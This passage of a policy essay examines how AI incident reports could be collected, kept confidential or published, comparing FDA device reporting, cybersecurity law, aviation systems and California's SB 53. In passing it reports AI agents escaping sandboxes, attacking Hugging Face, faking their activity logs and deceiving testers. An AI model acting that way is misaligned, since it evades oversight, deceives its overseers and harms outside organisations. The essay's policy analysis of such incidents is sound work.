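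In March 2019 KFF Health News (then Kaiser Health News) revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into this hidden collection since 2016. The incidents involved about 100 types of device, including breathing machines and balloon pumps that surgeons insert into blood vessels. Manufacturers still had to report deaths publicly. Even a recent FDA commissioner hadn't known the programme existed, according to KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports*.

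A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, would have missed many reports. According to *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*, another KFF article republished by the Cancer Prevention and Treatment Fund, MAUDE showed fewer than 100 stapler injuries in 2016, while the hidden collection received nearly 10,000 stapler reports. The second figure includes malfunctions that hurt nobody, so the gap in injuries was smaller than the gap between these figures.

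The hidden collection eventually held about 56,000 reports about surgical staplers. One surgeon who had suspected that reports were missing told KFF Health News that the total "kind of blew my mind". Another wondered why the FDA, which had the information all along, hadn't tightened its rules on staplers much earlier.

The FDA stopped accepting hidden stapler reports in February 2019, a month before the investigation appeared, so journalists were not solely responsible for the change. In June it ended the whole programme and released about six million reports. According to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*, further FDA disclosures showed more than 350,000 apparent breast implant injuries in summary reports. In 2021 the FDA moved staplers for internal use into a stricter category, which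 requires manufacturers to submit evidence before selling a new model.

Publication gave doctors information they lacked and put the regulator under pressure to act. The benefit of the secrecy is less clear. The FDA wanted to save paperwork on problems it already understood, and manufacturers were legally required to report anyway. Companies whose devices weren't in the programme filed many public reports under their own names. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to.

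The record of medical device reports suggests that companies keep reporting even when the public can read what they file, though manufacturers may well hold back some reports for fear of bad press. Pilots in Denmark reported less when their reports became public, but they had no duty to report and their own careers were at risk.

A reporting duty also has to be clear. Wei and Heim describe car makers that exploited vague federal rules on which documents about safety defects they had to hand over. The companies denied that defects existed or that the defects affected safety, and one later issued a recall for the problem it had denied.

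### Cybersecurity's unfinished test

Since 2002, American companies have been able to report threats to critical infrastructure, such as power grids and pipelines, in confidence. The U.S. Code exempts this information from the Freedom of Information Act if companies volunteer it and label it correctly, and generally forbids using it against them in civil lawsuits without their consent. Despite these strong protections, the government didn't get enough information about the threats. After hackers compromised the software company SolarWinds and shut down the Colonial Pipeline, Congress decided that voluntary cooperation had failed.

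The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 makes reporting mandatory instead of voluntary. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), companies will have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security.

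The act also gives companies more protection than any AI law does. Reports are exempt from FOIA and from state and local records laws, and filing one doesn't waive legal privilege. Regulators generally can't base enforcement on information they have only because a company reported it to CISA. Courts can't admit the report as evidence. Companies remain liable for the incident itself if someone can prove it by other means.

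If a company does not report, CISA can ask it for information and then issue a subpoena, and CISA may pass what the subpoena produces to prosecutors or regulators. The act thus gives companies a legal reason to report before CISA asks. Under SB 53, the only legal reason to report is to avoid penalties.

Other companies may learn from the reports because CISA can share the information if it anonymises the victim. FindLaw's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* shows that this requirement applies whether CISA shares the information with infrastructure operators or the public. California's law has no similar way to share reports with other AI developers.

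None of this has taken effect for private companies. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for finalising it. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. Only federal civilian agencies must report for now. Many commenters on the proposal wanted a narrower rule and less paperwork. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that four years after the act passed, the government still has no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

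Because of the delay, nobody can yet compare reporting before and after the new protections. The older evidence favours mandatory reporting. Between 2002 and 2022, reporting was voluntary and companies had confidentiality and protection from lawsuits, but Congress concluded that too few reported. Confidentiality may have brought in some reports that companies would otherwise have withheld, but not enough to make a mandate unnecessary.

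Research on data breaches supports the case for scrutiny. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that when states required companies to report breaches to the attorney general, consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. Companies may have improved their security to avoid having to report to an official who could sue them. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

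The complaints came from consumers, so they are an independent check on whether companies became safer. They don't show how much public exposure contributed, because several attorneys general also publish the notices they receive, and a company might have feared the attorney general, the publicity or both.

### From pilots to AI companies

People who want confidential reporting for AI often cite aviation, where pilots report to the ASRS voluntarily, as individuals, and the agency that receives their reports has no power over their licences. An AI company, by contrast, reports because the law requires it, and the officials who read its report can usually pass it to someone who can sue or fine the company.

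Wei and Heim doubt that the ASRS model would transfer to AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, so they might not join a voluntary system, just as most railways did not join theirs. Several of the FAA's other programmes depend on unions, and AI companies have almost none. The FAA also works closely with airlines, and an AI regulator that worked as closely with AI companies could end up serving their interests.

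Their study reviewed existing research on American systems they selected, and didn't measure what happened when a rule changed. It concentrated on harm caused by AI systems and set aside attacks on those systems, so its conclusions apply better to injuries caused by a model than to the theft of its weights.

They also found that few systems successfully pursue both learning and accountability, because each goal calls for a different design. Protecting people who report failures helps others learn from those failures, but it conflicts with using the reports to hold companies responsible. The California and EU AI laws use a single report for both purposes. The Institute of Medicine's plan avoided the conflict by splitting reports according to how much harm had occurred.

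NASA earned pilots' trust by keeping their names from the FAA and having no power to punish them. California's choice of Cal OES to receive reports looks a little like the FAA's choice of NASA, but Cal OES can send reports to the attorney general, who can use them in court. A company therefore has no more reason to confide in Cal OES than in a regulator.

Hiding the reporter's identity would also work less well for AI companies. Thousands of pilots fly into the same airport, so a report without a name could have come from any of them. There are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had failed.

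The aviation evidence applies better to reporting inside AI companies. Before a company can report that a model evaded its monitoring, an engineer has to notice and tell a manager, and that engineer may have set up the monitoring badly. The engineer faces much the same choice as a Danish air traffic controller before 2001. If employers promised not to punish honest mistakes, more failures might reach the company's lawyers, even if every report to the government later became public. Keeping reports from journalists wouldn't protect the engineer in the same way, since the employer already knows who spoke up.

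The closest comparisons for a company's own decision to report are device makers and businesses that must report data breaches. Like AI developers, they have lawyers, competitors and a duty to report. Their record suggests that clear duties and credible penalties can get companies to report even when the reports are not confidential, at least for harm that outsiders might discover. It is weaker evidence that companies would report failures nobody else would notice, such as a model that deceived its testers and then did no damage.

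Cybersecurity reports may soon provide a better test. Many of the companies that must file them will be large and face strict deadlines, and they will have both secrecy and protection from enforcement based on the report. If they report far more than they volunteered before, the increase will reflect the new duty as well as the new protections, so CISA would need another way to separate the two effects. It could look at the incidents it learns of from stolen data for sale, criminals' announcements and security firms, and calculate the share that companies had already reported. That share would show how candid the companies had been.

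## What can be published without discouraging reports or helping attackers?

Several older reporting systems publish some of the information they collect and keep the rest secret. NASA removes pilots' names and publishes their accounts. Minnesota names hospitals, but only for a short list of serious errors. The select agent programme publishes totals. Lawmakers could adapt any of these approaches for AI. They could also let legislators, investigators or auditors read the secret files on the public's behalf.

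Two hypothetical incidents, an accident and a theft, make the options easier to compare. In the accident, an AI agent escapes its sandbox through a flaw in software that many companies use, and its developer stops it before it does any harm. In the theft, described earlier, someone uses a contractor's password to copy the weights of an unreleased model.

### Yearly totals

A yearly total shows how many incidents companies reported, but not whether a rise comes from more failures or more candid reporting. Totals are more useful when officials break them down by cause, as the select agent agencies did for Congress in 2015. A table for AI could count how many AI agents escaped through software flaws and how many through badly configured networks. If one cause dominated, every developer would know what to check first, and categories this broad wouldn't help a thief find any company's weak spot.

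If a published total includes thefts, a thief can learn from it whether the victim has noticed. If California announced in February 2027 that a developer had reported a theft of weights in January, the thief could destroy the evidence or sell the copy before the police caught them. Publishing the total a year later would give the thief much less warning. Officials could also count thefts under a wider category, such as unauthorised access to a company's systems.

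Totals cost the reporting organisation nothing as long as nobody can tell which organisation they refer to.

### One company among six

If an annual report disclosed only that one incident had occurred, someone guessing at random among the 230 organisations registered for select agents would have a 0.4% chance of picking the right one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the industry association's six members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. If they were the only large developers, a random guess would have a 17% chance of being right. With 15 developers, the most the EU code's drafters expected it to cover, the chance would still be about 7%.

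Each added detail shrinks the group further.

| What the reader knows | Laboratories that fit | AI developers that fit |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation had an incident | 230 | 6 |
| It wasn't the reader's own employer | 229 | 5 |
| One detail about the organisation | About 30, if it was a federal laboratory | 2, if it was about to release a model and only two companies were |

Journalists could then identify the company by calling all six. Five would readily say the incident wasn't theirs, and the sixth would decline to comment. Journalists wouldn't call 230 laboratories, and a laboratory that declined to comment wouldn't stand out from the many that didn't answer.

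Pooling several years of incidents into one report wouldn't help, because it adds incidents without adding companies. Statisticians usually deal with small groups by withholding small counts. The agency that runs Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people, doesn't release counts of one to 10 patients. If California applied the same rule to companies, it couldn't publish a figure until 11 had reported something, and there may not be 11 large frontier developers.

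Anonymity can even leave a company worse off than being named. Readers who correctly guess which company had an incident won't know whether it was minor or whether staff dealt with it in an hour, while a named summary would let the company explain this.

If the law required developers to report every escape from a sandbox, each of the six would probably have some to report, and a published figure would no longer single anyone out. But people would compare companies, and one that reported 80 escapes would look worse than one that reported five, even if the second had also had 80 and missed 75 of them. The army's infectious disease institute had a similar problem when it started recording pinholes in gloves, and solved it by explaining the change.

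### California's first annual report

SB 53's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's register of required reports, California Agency Reports, already lists due dates up to 2038. The first summary may be late, because Cal OES has for years missed legal deadlines for reviews of how the state handled fires and other disasters. More than 100 of these reviews are overdue, according to Margolis in *Why California is years late on mandated disaster reports*.

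The summary must cover the critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since the previous edition, according to the text of the law on the legal site Counsel Stack. The first edition should go back to January 2026. It will probably miss the end of the year, because a company that discovers an incident on 20 December has until 4 January to report it.

Cal OES could publish the number of incidents, the category of each, and whether each involved a company's internal use of a model, which the reporting form covers. It could include incidents that members of the public reported, if it chose to review those reports. It could also disclose how many reports fell below the legal threshold, since the act neither requires nor forbids doing so.

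Cal OES can't name companies. It would have trouble listing causes, because the reporting form doesn't have to ask for them. A theft of model weights that has hurt nobody wouldn't count as an incident.

The summary could well report zero critical safety incidents. Cal OES has already told the legislature that the Hugging Face intrusion fell short of the threshold. Yet the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of 18 November, refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A count of zero six weeks later could be consistent with that statement, but the summary would need to explain how little the legal definition covers.

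If Cal OES instead reconsidered in light of the faked logs that METR and Redwood found, and counted the intrusion as deception, the summary would list one incident. It would not name the company, but every reader would know the incident was OpenAI's.

A total of five incidents would raise a different problem, because readers couldn't tell whether five companies had one incident each or one company had five, which would be much more worrying. Cal OES could publish the number of companies that reported as well as the number of incidents. That would do the companies little harm and would not help a thief.

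### Summaries without the dangerous details

A public summary of the accident could explain that an agent reached the internet through a service that fetches software, that staff noticed after six hours, and that the company has since closed the connection. It would leave out the name of the software and the method the agent used. Outsiders could then judge whether six hours was too slow, and other developers could check their own systems. The company would get some bad publicity and might face a legal claim.

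A summary of the theft could describe roughly what the stolen model can do and which authorities are investigating. Police would want to withhold details that only the thief would know, such as whose password was used, because those details help them test tips and confessions.

A company that decides which parts of its own report are too dangerous to publish will be tempted to label embarrassing passages as security risks. California could adopt SB 53's rule for published frameworks, which lets developers redact passages if they explain why. The rule would work better for incident reports than for frameworks, because Cal OES would already have the full report and could challenge doubtful redactions. With so few developers, checking redactions wouldn't take officials much time.

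### Release after a delay

Security researchers already delay publishing the details of software flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix one before publishing. The same approach would suit the accident, because its details are dangerous only while other companies still run the flawed software.

If a developer has let the public download a model's weights, it can't fix flaws in the copies people already have. A rule that delayed publishing a report until the flaw was fixed would keep reports of these flaws secret forever, so the rule would need a deadline. Officials could then publish the report and withhold only the passage that would still help an attacker.

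Delaying publication spares a company bad publicity while it is still dealing with the incident, and the model may be obsolete by the time the report comes out. But if the delay is long, injured people could learn what happened only after their time to sue has run out.

A theft should be disclosed in two stages. Other developers should hear within days, because a contractor whose password was stolen may work for them too. The full account can wait until the police have made an arrest or no longer need the secrecy, but it also needs a final deadline, because an investigation into an unknown thief may never end. SB 53's exemption has no time limit. One possible limit is five years, after which the EU courts consider that business information has usually lost its sensitivity.

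### Naming companies only for grave harm

Naming institutions only in the worst cases, as the Institute of Medicine proposed for hospitals, does little to discourage candid reporting, because a death is hard to hide anyway. For AI, it is difficult to decide which incidents are grave enough. The known escapes of 2026 don't appear to have injured anyone, so under a rule based on deaths and injuries no company would have been named, not even the one whose agents spent days attacking Hugging Face.

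It would be better to name companies whenever an incident reaches an outsider. The outsider can usually discover the incident anyway, so the threat of publicity gives the developer little extra reason to hide it. The accident was a near miss, so it would stay confidential under this rule.

The rule doesn't work for the theft, which outsiders may never notice even though the danger could be enormous. Always naming companies that report stolen weights would discourage the reports the state most needs, but never naming them would leave people who depend on a company's security unaware that it had failed. Officials could decide case by case, and withhold the name unless the stolen model could help someone cause mass harm. Penalties for concealing a theft would then have to be the main incentive to report, and SB 53's penalties are too small for that.

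### Letting others read the files

Legislators can find out whether officials acted on a report while keeping the report confidential. This does the company little harm unless the report leaks or leads to a hostile hearing, and a thief would learn something only from a leak. Officials could give legislators a full account of an accident and leave the technical details out of a briefing on a theft. But legislators who have promised secrecy can't explain to voters what worries them, and under SB 53 they see only what officials choose to send.

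An independent investigator would tell the public much more. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States but can't fine anyone, publishes its findings and names the airline. Federal law bars using the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The board doesn't release cockpit voice recordings, only the parts of the transcript relevant to the crash. An AI investigator could read an agent's full activity logs and publish only the passages that explain what went wrong.

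METR and Redwood came closest to this role in 2026, but they had to accept OpenAI's limits on what they could examine. An investigator with legal powers wouldn't have to. An investigation would take months of the company's staff time and bring bad publicity, so it would suit incidents that reached outsiders rather than every near miss. There are so few developers that one small team could probably investigate all such incidents. After a theft, the team would have to wait for the police before publishing.

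Auditors would disclose less about each incident, but they could show how candid a company is. Suppose an auditor finds 100 escapes in a developer's logs for one year. Staff noticed 60 of them and reported 45. The auditor could publish that the company noticed 60% of its escapes and reported 75% of those it noticed, without describing any individual escape. A regulator can't work out either percentage from the number of reports alone. The percentages would also be fairer to a careful company than a bare total, because good detection would count in its favour.

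Auditors can find only what the logs recorded, and OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs. Publishing detection rates for thefts would also be dangerous, since a company known to notice only 30% of intrusions would be an attractive target. An auditor who found such a weakness should tell the company and the state, and publish the finding only after the company has fixed the weakness.

Auditors may also go easy on the companies that hire them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to the Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

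### Which incidents companies should report

The 2026 proposals disagree most about near misses. The Frontier Model Forum published its brief on 12 May, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion. It recommends requiring reports only of incidents defined precisely, by concrete thresholds or kinds of harm. Companies would share near misses voluntarily. The Forum argues that broad definitions would make serious cases hard to pick out and vague ones would lead companies to report inconsistently.

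The concern about vagueness is justified, as the argument over SB 53's deception category shows. The concern about volume is weaker, because the select agent programme handled 282 reports in 2024 and a state that oversees a few developers could presumably manage as many.

The Forum's alternative is an agreement its members signed in March 2025. They share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, and may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum warns that members share less if they fear that doing so will lead to penalties or lawsuits, or help competitors. It reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but doesn't describe any.

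OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, yet Anthropic reviewed its old tests after OpenAI's public announcement. Members may still have shared useful warnings under the agreement that outsiders never heard about. Hugging Face isn't a member, so it would not have received them.

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report stolen weights and losses of control even when nobody has been hurt. More generally, they want reports of whatever would most change officials' understanding of the risks. They would require less detail about this wide range of incidents than about a narrower group. An agency could adjust the definitions by regulation, so companies could stop reporting a type of incident once officials understood it well. This would address much of the Forum's concern about the volume of reports without making near-miss reports voluntary.

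OpenAI took a middle position on 21 August. It asked that SB 53 cover models still in training or testing, and that developers monitor them for possible serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and probably the breach of Australia's Medicare portal.

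OpenAI's definition doesn't cover the theft of OpenAI's own weights, because it requires the confidential information to belong to someone else. It probably also wouldn't cover a model that deceived its developer without attacking anyone. OpenAI had opposed Senator Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, and supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. Nathan Calvin, who followed the company's lobbying, was sceptical of its account of that history but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers.

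Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). California's legislative session was about to end when OpenAI made its request. In November the state was still only recommending broader reporting, in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report Newsom had commissioned with advice from four outside experts.

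### Deadlines and checks

The November report would cut SB 53's 15-day deadline to 48 hours. The Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already analysed the cause. Arnold and Llerena think companies could report many incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, more slowly. They also think that where fast reporting would interfere with the response, companies could send a simple notice first and details later.

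The two positions are compatible if the state asks for a little information within 48 hours and much more afterwards, as the select agent rules do. If California shortened the deadline without requiring companies to update their first reports, Cal OES would receive reports sooner, but they might contain less information.

The proposals also differ over who should check the reports. California's report recommends licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those who aren't independent enough. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies so that companies couldn't choose their own, which responds directly to Saurous's worry. Arnold and Llerena want auditors too, along with official powers to investigate when a report leaves out something important.

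The Carnegie guide by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, published on 10 November, also favours checking. It argues that California should trust companies to design their own safety practices but needs independent ways to verify what they disclose. It treats how officials sort incoming incident information as one of the design choices that will shape the system for years. Besides the writers who have since joined Cal OES and Anthropic, one adviser has moved to OpenAI, so the group knows both the officials and the companies well, and may be too close to them.

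### What the proposals would keep secret

Arnold and Llerena give the most thought to secrecy. They want clear confidentiality rules to protect companies' intellectual property, but they also want officials to share reports with governors, legislatures, the federal government and allied countries. They would let the government inform the public and vulnerable companies "where appropriate". They don't set a test for when release is appropriate, so an official who prefers secrecy could decide that it never is.

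They also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports to government, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. Because there are so few developers, this would do little to hide a company from an experienced official. It would also make it harder to ask follow-up questions, which would weaken the investigative powers they recommend.

The other proposals focus on getting information to officials. Neither the Forum's brief nor the Carnegie guide's summary discusses releasing incident reports to the public, and the brief's comparison of channels lists only regulators and oversight bodies as users of the reports. OpenAI's request, as The Next Web describes it, doesn't address secrecy, although Hugging Face's chief executive had called 18 days earlier for a law requiring companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

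The governor's summary of California's report promises more openness about the use of AI to build better AI, but doesn't mention changing the public-records exemption for incidents. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra wants to put "full incident reporting" into law, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. If they widen the reporting duty but keep the exemption, Cal OES will receive many more reports, and the public will still get only a yearly summary of them.
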